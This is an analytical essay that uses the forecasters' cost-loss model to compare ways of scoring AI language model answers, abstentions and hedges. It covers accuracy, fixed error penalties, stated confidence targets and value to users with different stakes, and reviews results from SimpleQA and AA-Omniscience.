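# Scoring AI answers, abstentions and hedges by what they are worth to users with different stakes

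## The cost-loss model and its translation to AI answers

Developers compare AI language models by giving them large sets of questions with known answers and marking their responses. The most common mark is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 15 has an accuracy of 60%. Wrong answers and declined questions count the same, regardless of who asked or what they did with the answer.

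The same answer can serve one person well and another badly. Suppose a trivia player and a pharmacist working out a dose both receive the same AI answer, which is 80% likely to be right. The trivia player should probably go with it, but the pharmacist should not, at least without looking the dose up. It isn't obvious what single score that answer should get. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same contrast between a slip in a practice algebra problem, which does little harm, and a wrong medication dose, which may cause an overdose or delay urgent treatment.

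Weather forecasters have worked on this problem for about a century. Their simplest tool is the cost-loss model, which describes what a forecast is worth to someone who can either pay for a precaution or take the risk. Applied to AI, it provides a common basis for comparing four ways of scoring: counting only correct answers, taking points off for wrong ones, grading a model's stated confidence, and working out what the answers are worth to each kind of user.

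### The weather model

Take someone with one thing to lose to the weather and one way to protect it. Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article for the newsletter of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, uses icy roads. A road authority can grit tonight at a cost C. If it doesn't grit and ice forms, the delays and accidents cost L. The expense in each case is:

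| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Grit the road | C | C |
| Do not grit | L | 0 |

Let q be the probability of ice. Gritting costs C whatever happens. Not gritting costs L with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is qL. Gritting is therefore the cheaper course when qL > C, or equivalently when

q > C/L.

The user's cost-loss ratio, C/L, is written α below. Only values between 0 and 1 matter, since a precaution isn't worth taking if it costs more than the loss it prevents.

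If gritting costs $1,000 and an untreated icy road costs $8,000, then α = 0.125. On a night with a 20% chance of ice, leaving the road untreated costs $1,600 on average, so the authority should grit. On a night with a 10% chance, it costs $800, so the authority should not grit. Over 100 nights at 20%, gritting every time costs $100,000 and never gritting costs about $160,000. Because the rule minimizes long-run expense, gritting is the right decision on each of these nights, even though the grit is wasted on about 80 of them.

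The ratio of 0.125 comes from a study of winter road-gritting. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites it along with ratios of 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. Because their stakes differ, a raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should cover the crop at a 4% chance of rain, while a road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should not grit the roads at a 4% chance of ice.

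Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* credits the meteorologist J. C. Thompson with what was apparently the first proposal of the cost-loss problem in this form, in 1950, as a consequence of "the principle of calculated risk". Gringorten derived an equivalent model the same year, and Ångström and Bilham had each published something similar in 1922 for forecasts without probabilities. Liljas and Murphy (1994), in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*, found that Ångström already characterized users by the cost of protection relative to the "risked value" and argued that someone would have to estimate these costs and losses. Thompson and Brier published a formal derivation of the decision rule in 1955. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972), a study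 for NASA, states the rule as protect when PL > C and calls C/L the "critical ratio".

Allan Murphy, Liljas's co-author, turned the rule into a way of grading forecasts. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with his premise that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value only by influencing their users' decisions. According to Wilks, Murphy was apparently the first to define a score that measures forecasts by their economic value, in 1977. Forecasters then seem to have neglected the score for nearly 25 years, until others rediscovered it.

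### From weather to answers

In the AI version of the model, the adverse event is a wrong answer. The precaution is to check the answer, in a reference work or by asking someone else, at a cost C. The loss L is what the user suffers by relying on a wrong answer.

Write p for the probability that the answer is right. The event then has probability 1 − p, and the weather rule becomes: check when 1 − p > C/L. Turned round, the user should rely on the answer when

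p > 1 − C/L.

The right-hand side is the user's confidence threshold, t. A user who can check an answer easily and would suffer badly from an error has a small C/L, and so a threshold close to 1.

It is convenient to measure everything against a user who always checks and so pays C on every question. Relying on a right answer costs nothing, which is a gain of C. Relying on a wrong answer costs L instead of C, which is a gain of C − L, a negative number. The average gain from relying is

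pC + (1 − p)(C − L) = C − (1 − p)L,

and this is positive exactly when p > 1 − C/L.

Some invented but reasonable numbers show how the trivia player and the pharmacist differ. Suppose the trivia player finds looking something up half as annoying as being wrong, so α = 0.5 and t = 0.5. At p = 0.8, relying on the answer gains C − 0.2L, which is 0.6C because L = 2C. For the pharmacist, suppose a wrong dose is a hundred times as bad as the trouble of looking it up, so α = 0.01 and t = 0.99. At the same p, relying on the answer gains C − 20C, or −19C. The pharmacist would do far better to check, and the gain from the answer is then zero.

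An abstention is a response that declines to give an answer, such as "I don't know". In the cost-loss model, it forces the user to take the precaution of looking elsewhere and incur C, just like a user who always checks, so the gain is 0. Lei and colleagues penalize models for needless refusals on similar grounds, since a person who still needs the information may turn to customer support or another system, which uses resources. Replacing the 80% answer with an abstention loses 0.6C for the trivia player but saves 19C for a pharmacist who would have trusted the answer.

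### The same payoffs in different units

A right answer has a payoff of C, a wrong answer C − L, and an abstention 0. Several scoring rules in machine learning are these payoffs in different units, but this is easy to miss because their inventors use the same letters for different things.

Dividing by L gives α, α − 1 and 0, or 1 − t, −t and 0 in terms of the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to train and test a language model. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a mistake scores −0.85 and "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score for answering is p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p exceeds t.

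Dividing by C instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and 1 − L/C for a wrong one. The points lost on a wrong answer are the error penalty, λ:

λ = L/C − 1 = t/(1 − t).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, test models with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also give an equivalent version with no penalty, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Each of these scores equals 1 minus the user's expense in units of L, where the expense is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and α for an abstention, after which the user pays for a check.

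The table sets out the conversions. Its last column gives the average gain from relying on the 80% answer, counted in checks saved.

| User | α = C/L | t = 1 − α | λ = t/(1 − t) | Gain from relying at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs as much as an error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Trivia player | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Checking costs a quarter of an error | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Checking costs a tenth of an error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | −1 |
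| Pharmacist | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | −19 |

The top row is accuracy. With λ = 0, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. This is the right score for a user who finds checking as bad as being wrong.

Two more rules belong to the family. Statisticians have long used Chow's rejection rule, and *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, applies it to AI answers. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fraction α of that, the system should abstain whenever its best answer has a probability no higher than 1 − α. Lei and colleagues score answerable questions at +1 for a correct answer, minus a cost for a wrong one that varies from question to question, and −2 for a refusal in their main setting. The 3-point gap between a right answer and a refusal corresponds to C, and the gap between a right answer and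 a wrong one, which is 1 plus the error cost, corresponds to L. A question with an error cost of 14 therefore has α = C/L = 3/15 = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, which matches the result of their own formula for when to answer.

Changing the unit multiplies all three of a user's payoffs by the same positive number, which doesn't change that user's best choice. The unit does matter when someone adds up scores from users with different ratios, because dividing by L weights those users differently than dividing by C does.

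### What the user has to know

The rule needs p, and so far we have assumed that the user knows it. In practice, the user mostly learns p from the response, if at all. A hedge is an answer with a sign of its uncertainty, in words or as a number, such as "probably 30 September" or "30 September, 70% sure". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a looser case, where the uncertainty shows in a less specific answer, "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30".

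In the cost-loss model, a hedge lets users with different stakes each choose well when given the same answer. If an answer with an 80% chance of being right is labeled "80%", the trivia player can rely on it and the pharmacist can check it. If the model abstains, both have to look elsewhere. If it gives a bare answer, they can judge it only by what they know of the model's overall accuracy. If that is 80%, the pharmacist has to check every answer, including those that were nearly certain.

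According to Wilks, Gringorten used the cost-loss model in 1950 to help illustrate why the forecaster and the decision maker should keep separate roles, which probability forecasts allow them to do. A forecaster who says only "adverse weather" or "no adverse weather" has to choose a probability cut-off, and so assumes a particular cost-loss ratio for the user. In Wilks's example, the yes-or-no forecasts were worth as much as the probabilities only to users whose ratio equalled the cut-off, and for many other users they were worse than no forecast. Meteorologists plot such comparisons across all ratios as a value curve. An AI system that decides for itself when to say "I don't know" also assumes a cost-loss ratio for its users.

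The stated number also has to be about right. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives at 70% are correct. Wilks reports that official American forecasts of the chance of rain have shown excellent calibration over many years, so a user can apply the rule to them without adjustment. Where calibration is poor, a record of past performance can be used to partly correct it. Richardson notes that forecasters can relabel probabilities that run too high or too low, and Terven and colleagues do this for a language model, fitting a correction on 500 trivia questions before they compare its confidence with the threshold. If answers given at 90% have been right 75% of the time, the user should read 90% as 75%. This works only if the new questions resemble the old ones.

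Calibration alone is not enough, though. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its hedges which answers to check. To be useful to the pharmacist, it would have to identify some answers that are more than 99% likely to be right.

### What the model takes for granted

The derivation assumes the user has two actions, to rely or to check. In practice, precautions come in grades. A pharmacist might glance at a label, consult a reference or call the prescriber. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, handles graded precautions by replacing the two-by-two table with a larger one that gives an expense for every pairing of decision and weather. The best choice is still the one with the lowest average expense, but a single cost-loss ratio no longer describes the user.

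Checking also has to remove the whole loss, as gritting removes all the danger from ice. For AI answers, this means that a check must always catch the error and supply the right answer. It must also cost the same C whether the user starts from a doubtful answer or from "I don't know". If confirming a proposed answer is easier than finding one from nothing, an abstention leaves the user worse off than an answer the user goes on to check, and should score less than 0.

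The user must also be risk neutral, caring only about average expense over many decisions. Thompson doubted that this holds for people with little capital, who could be ruined by a run of losses. Carter finds that such users generally protect more often than they would under the C/L rule. For AI answers, that would mean checking at confidence levels where a user following the rule would rely on the answer. C and L need not be money. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in the loss from a disaster, provided that someone can put a number on it. Whether anyone can do so for users of an AI system is an empirical question.

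## The case for scoring accuracy alone

Scoring accuracy alone is convenient for benchmark builders because they don't have to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Any score that separates errors from abstentions has to put a number on the difference, and benchmark builders don't agree on the number. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) deduct 1 point for a wrong answer in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from a store of documents, deducts 4. The first penalty suits a user with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and the second a user with a threshold of 0.8, and switching between them can change which model scores higher. Even Kalai and colleagues, who want benchmarks to penalize errors, call it impractical to match the penalty to real harms, because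 these vary with the problem, the application and the users.

### What accuracy has in its favor

Jackson and colleagues use a headline score that penalizes errors, but they also report accuracy, both to allow comparison with other benchmarks and to measure a model's knowledge. They argue that this knowledge matters even for models that can search the web, since a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search well.

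A model also can't raise its accuracy by declining hard questions. Scores that give credit for caution are easier to raise this way. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined all 6,000 questions would score 0 on their index and rank 4th of the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions. They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A model that declined everything would have a perfect rate of 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

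Models that abstain to avoid errors also withhold right answers. Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and added a simple filter against errors. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. With the filter, wrong answers from xAI's Grok 4 fell from about 47 to 15 per 100 questions, but its right answers also fell, from 49 to 36. For each of the four models, between a fifth and a third of the answers the filter removed were right, as calculated from the published scores. A user who would rather have all the removed answers, including the wrong ones, could reasonably object to the filter.

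Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* quotes Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who argues that people used to confident answers would quickly abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance 30% of the time. This is a prediction rather than a finding, and it concerns what people like, which can include confident answers that leave them worse off.

### Why a guess always beats an abstention

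The main objection to scoring accuracy alone is that it rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

The proof is short. Take a question with a finite list of possible responses, some of which are abstentions. The grader gives each response either 1 or 0. Every abstention gets 0, and at least one response gets 1. The model doesn't know which responses earn the point, but its beliefs give each response r some probability P(r) of earning it, and P(r) is also the expected score of r. Since at least one response is sure to earn the point, the probabilities add up to at least 1:

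Σ P(r) ≥ 1.

Abstentions add nothing to this sum, so at least one real answer must have a probability above zero. That answer has a higher expected score than any abstention, whose expected score is 0.

The advantage of guessing over abstaining can be tiny. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that has no idea of someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it names a date, and no chance if it says it doesn't know. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the incentive to guess is much stronger in multiple-choice tests, because a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average.

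The proof is about scores and doesn't show that any particular model guesses. The proof still matters because developers use scores to choose between models, training data and training methods. Sometimes they also train models directly on scores. For example, they use GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, for reinforcement learning, where "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong number.

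### What popular benchmarks reward

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; two sets of competition mathematics problems; SWE-bench, a programming test in which a patch either passes or fails; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

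WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, is the partial exception. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" would probably score in that range. A "fair" reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. The one benchmark that gives an abstention any credit may therefore give more to a flawed answer. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the grading instructions, not from actual grades.

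Ten benchmarks from four leaderboards are not a random sample. HELM, the large collection of tests behind one of the leaderboards, also contains questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. One question describes two people, identified only by religion, fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions, create much the same incentives. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) finds that AgentBench, WebArena and GAIA all score only the outcome. An agent that lacks a necessary detail usually does at least as well by guessing as by stopping to ask. On WebArena, an agent that pauses to verify its work may run out of steps and get no credit. Grading by outcome can also reward doing nothing, which weakens the claim that scoring accuracy alone cannot. The same paper cites Zhu and colleagues, who found that an agent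 that gave only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and outscored GPT-4o. The grader accepted any result that matched the expected one, however the agent had arrived at it.

### The user for whom accuracy is the right score

In the cost-loss model, accuracy is the right score for a user with α = 1, for whom checking is as bad as an error. This user's confidence threshold is 0, so they should take any answer that has a chance of being right.

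Scoring by accuracy alone sets the penalty for errors at 0, which is as much a judgment about harm as setting it at 1 or 4. This undercuts the argument that accuracy needs no such judgment. A penalty of 0 also conflicts with the guidelines OpenAI publishes for its own models, which, according to Kalai and colleagues, rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

Still, some users have an α close to 1. Suppose a programmer needs a fix that would take an hour to write by hand, and has a reliable set of tests that takes a minute to run. If the model's fix is right, the programmer spends 1 minute. If it is wrong, the programmer spends 61, and if the model declines, 60. Subtracting the minute for testing from all three gives 0, 60 and 59, so α = 59/60, or about 0.98. On average, the programmer saves time by testing any fix with more than a 1-in-60 chance of working. Where errors show up quickly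 and do no damage in the meantime, accuracy is close to the right score, and this is probably the best defense of it for programming benchmarks. The defense assumes that the tests catch every error. The programmer could lose far more than an hour to a bug that gets past them.

### A cautious model and a guessing one

Ranking models by accuracy may suit few users, as a comparison OpenAI published in September 2025 shows. Kalai and colleagues give SimpleQA results for two of the company's models. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher by two points.

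If a user relies on every answer and looks up whatever the model declines, their loss is the share of wrong answers plus α times the share of declined questions. This loss is 0.26 + 0.52α with GPT-5-thinking-mini and 0.75 + 0.01α with o4-mini. The two are equal when 0.51α = 0.49, or α ≈ 0.96, and GPT-5-thinking-mini gives the smaller loss when α is below that.

| Cost-loss ratio α | Expense with GPT-5-thinking-mini | Expense with o4-mini | Expense of looking everything up |
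|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

The last column also matters because SimpleQA is hard and both models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A user with α below about 0.54 would have done best to ignore both models and look everything up. The cautious model was the best choice between 0.54 and 0.96, and the more accurate model was best only above 0.96. The programmer with the test suite is in that last group, but the trivia player and the pharmacist are not.

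Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison with GPT-5-mini as the cautious model. It got 16.0% right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. Those figures put the switch at 0.92 instead of 0.96, so readers shouldn't rely much on the second decimal. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. With those instructions, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

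This weakens the claim that accuracy measures what a model knows and not how cautious it is, because o4-mini led in the first run through its willingness to guess. The claim is much stronger when every model is told to guess. An open rubric, which states the scoring in the question, lets a developer test accuracy this way without penalizing caution elsewhere. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones.

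### What leading benchmarks report in late 2026

Those models are from 2025. Newer ones know far more, but accuracy and penalty scores still put different models first. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test with 3,000 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), with 54 to Claude Fable 5.1's 46.

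By these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 got 22% wrong and either declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If partial answers count as abstentions, the two models are equally good for users at α ≈ 0.65. Users with a higher α are better off with Claude Fable 5.1, and users with a lower α are better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, except that below about 0.07 it is again best to look everything up. Choosing by accuracy therefore gives many more users the right model here than in the o4-mini case. It is hard to tell how much of that is due to better models, because the two comparisons use different questions and OpenAI chose its pair to make a point.

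Benchmarks that combine many tests still give caution little weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's Intelligence Index, which averaged nine tests in November 2026. The index credits declining to answer only through AA-Omniscience, whose accuracy score has 10% of the index's weight and whose non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) has 5%. Another of the nine, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, requires each model to state its confidence, but the index counts only whether the answer is right. In a third, which tests agents on office software, an agent that breaks something it should have left alone gets zero for the task, the same as an agent that does nothing.

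A defender of accuracy could also fairly object that, because of the 5% share, one more right answer can slightly lower a model's total. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10, which is roughly the record of Claude Fable 5.1. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it answers one of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy rises by a point, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 22/31, or 71%, because the same 22 errors are a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. With the index's weights, the model gains 0.10 points for accuracy and loses 0.11 for hallucination.

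## The case for a stated penalty on wrong answers

A fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem. Each right answer adds one point, each wrong answer subtracts λ points, and each abstention leaves the score unchanged, whatever the model did on the other questions. The hard part is choosing λ. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark builders can choose almost any value, provided they state it in the question.

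### Chow's rule and exam penalties

The idea of penalizing errors to control abstention is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Chow considered systems that sort inputs into classes, such as machines that read printed characters. The system either names a class for each input or rejects the input, perhaps leaving it for a person. Chow's rule is to reject when p < 1 − α, where α is now the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error. This is the cost-loss rule with the machine making the decision instead of the user.

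The trade-off in Chow's title is between errors and rejections. Suppose a system starts by accepting everything and gradually raises its threshold to t. It first rejects the inputs it is least likely to get right. The last ones it rejects, just before the threshold reaches t, each have a probability of about t of being right. With t = 0.9, rejecting ten of these inputs gives up about nine right answers to avoid one error. This breaks even because, with α = 0.1, an error is as bad as ten rejections. Likewise, any filter that removes doubtful answers helps a user if the share of right answers among those it removes is below the user's threshold.

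Some exams have also deducted marks for wrong answers or, equivalently, given some credit for blanks, and have explained the marking in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the Mathematical Association of America's AMC tests, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE.

Exam penalties can be much smaller than the cost-loss model would suggest. Until 2016, the SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so a blind guess earned 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 points on average. For a question with k options, the penalty that cancels blind guessing is 1/(k − 1), which corresponds to a threshold of 1/k. This penalty removes the average gain from blind guessing, but it isn't based on the harm a wrong answer does. The formula is also little help for questions without options. If a question asked for someone's birthday,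 with 365 possible dates, the penalty would be 1/364 of a point, which would deter almost nobody from guessing.

Penalties also cause a problem with human test takers, because some of them dislike risk. With a penalty of 1, a student who is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. A nervous student may still leave the question blank to avoid a 40% chance of losing a point, so two students who know the same things can get different scores. Carter's risk-averse users of weather forecasts similarly protect more often than the C/L rule recommends. Risk aversion is probably less of a problem for AI models, because developers care about the average over thousands of questions, where luck mostly cancels out. But a model can be too cautious or too bold for other reasons, and a penalty score doesn't separate these faults from a lack of knowledge.

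### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues would add an instruction to each question telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, a threshold they call a confidence target. The instruction would also give the scoring rule, under which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

These are the cost-loss payoffs divided by C, with λ = L/C − 1 as before, so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to users with α = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1.

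The penalty is one less than L/C because a user who relies on a wrong answer has at least saved the cost of a check. For someone who finds an error ten times as bad as a check, λ is 9 and not 10. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which seems to be a misprint for 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.)

A model that maximizes its average score under a confidence target will answer when p > t, just as a user with threshold t would want.

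Researchers had penalized errors before, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues cite one notable exception, the 2025 "risk-informing" prompts of Wu and colleagues, which stated explicit penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the target in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench. They expect new tests with hidden penalties to have less effect, because developers would still care more about the established benchmarks, where guessing raises scores.

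It matters whether the model knows the penalty, because no fixed level of caution suits every penalty. Suppose three models know exactly the same things. Out of 100 questions, each has a 95% chance of being right on 40, a 70% chance on 30 and a 30% chance on the other 30. They differ only in which questions they answer. Their average scores, in points per 100 questions, are:

| Questions the model answers | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
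|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 68 | 36 | −28 | −220 |
| The 70 with at least a 70% chance | 59 | 48 | 26 | −40 |
| Only the 40 with a 95% chance | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

If the penalty is hidden, the winner is whichever model's behavior happens to suit the penalty the benchmark builder chose. A model that knows the penalty can choose the best row for each column and score 68, 48, 32 and 20. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that a single model may be best at every stated threshold, but that unstated thresholds force a trade-off on any model that is not always right.

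### One bit per question

A confidence target encourages a model to be honest only about whether its confidence is above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and a model that is 99% sure should both answer, and neither can gain points by saying how sure it is.

Suppose the model reports a confidence q, and the benchmark submits its answer when q > t and abstains otherwise. If the model's true confidence is 0.76, reporting 0.76 is optimal, but so is reporting 0.99, since the benchmark submits the answer either way. Statisticians call this score proper, because an honest report is never worse than a dishonest one, but not strictly proper, because some dishonest reports do equally well.

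This is enough for a user whose threshold is also 0.75, but users with lower or higher thresholds can lose out. The trivia player, with t = 0.5, would gain 0.2C on average by relying on an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but the model withholds it. The pharmacist, with t = 0.99, gets answers with an 80% chance of being right and can't distinguish them from nearly certain ones.

Asking the same question at several thresholds gives a rough estimate of the model's confidence. If a model answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, its confidence is presumably between 0.75 and 0.9. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that answers only when it is confident enough for the threshold, whatever the threshold is. They would audit this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. The model never has to state a probability, which they note can sound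 unnatural, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. The audit also avoids having to add up a model's probabilities over the many ways of phrasing one answer. But a user who asks once, at one threshold, still learns only whether the model was confident enough to answer.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* on whether different ways of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method for reducing errors. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed it to grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They wanted a model to get as many questions right as possible without attempting those it wasn't confident about. But developers often report SimpleQA accuracy as the headline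 result.

The experiment, run in February 2026, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method for reducing errors was the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers.

With a closed rubric, the researchers gave the models only the question, while with an open rubric they added that abstaining would earn 0, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These rewards are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and a small trial that described the scoring as penalties produced similar results. When abstaining earned no credit, the researchers instructed the models always to guess. The check couldn't end in an abstention in that case, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers.

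The table gives average scores per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed, λ = 0 | Closed, λ = 1 | Open, λ = 0 | Open, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

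The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, because it removes some right answers, and removing wrong answers doesn't raise accuracy. A developer who went by accuracy would therefore reject the check, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per 100 questions. The check raises every score in the other three columns. All of these differences are statistically significant.

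By Chow's reasoning, a small penalty for wrong answers would have been enough for the check to raise scores. At most about a third of the answers that the check removed were right, so it raises all four models' scores at any threshold above roughly 0.35, which corresponds to a penalty of a little over 0.5. For GPT-5, a penalty of about 0.25 would be enough.

The models did much worse at higher penalties. With open rubrics and penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at λ = 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right, even though the rubric it was given awarded 75% of the credit for abstaining. At λ = 9, fewer than nine in ten were right. The models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but not nearly enough. The check again improved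 their scores.

One can calculate closed-rubric scores at these penalties from the table, because changing the penalty doesn't change a model's answers when the penalty isn't stated in advance. *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code, describes the same procedure of collecting the answers once and rescoring them. The results are rough because the table's scores have only two decimals.

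| Model | Closed, λ = 3 | Closed, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.13 → 0.34 | −1.8 → −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | −0.83 → 0.00 | −3.5 → −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.92 → −0.09 | −3.7 → −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.53 → −0.26 | −2.3 → −1.5 |

For a user with α = 0.25, Gemini 3 Pro with the check was clearly better than looking everything up. For a user with α = 0.1, no model was clearly better than looking everything up, with or without the check.

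Some of the benefit comes from having a penalty, whether or not it is stated. Under the closed rubric with λ = 1, where the penalty is hidden, adding the check raised scores by at least as much as it did under the open rubric. A developer who scored models with a hidden penalty would therefore have adopted the check too. Without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, adding the check under a hidden penalty helped more than stating the penalty did. Scores were highest with both the check and a stated penalty.

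The other benefit of open rubrics is that the check no longer lowers accuracy, though this is partly a result of the design. At λ = 0, the small gains of 0.01 or 0.02 come from choosing the better of two answers, not from withholding doubtful ones, so it would be misleading to say that the same method wins at every penalty.

 Still, a method can only adapt in this way if the model knows how errors count, which is the argument for stating the penalty.

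The experiment is weaker evidence about which model is best. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy with a closed rubric but came second at λ = 1, which shows how much the ranking depends on the penalty. The researchers used default settings, did not adjust for cost, and caution that this was not a controlled comparison of models. It is also unclear which version of one model they tested, since *Reproducing the experiments* lists GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5. The scores leave out the cost of the check, which requires a second answer and a comparison for every question.

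### Benchmarks with a fixed penalty

Some benchmarks penalize errors by the same amount on every question. The main example is AA-Omniscience, whose questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues borrowed from Wei and colleagues the idea of a deduction for each wrong answer, and set that deduction, λ, to 1. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic used the same "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6.

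AA-Omniscience's rubric is somewhere between open and closed. Its instructions tell models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A model that answers whenever it is 50% sure and one that waits until it is 90% sure both follow the instructions. If they know the same things, the first will score higher because its threshold happens to be the one the benchmark rewards.

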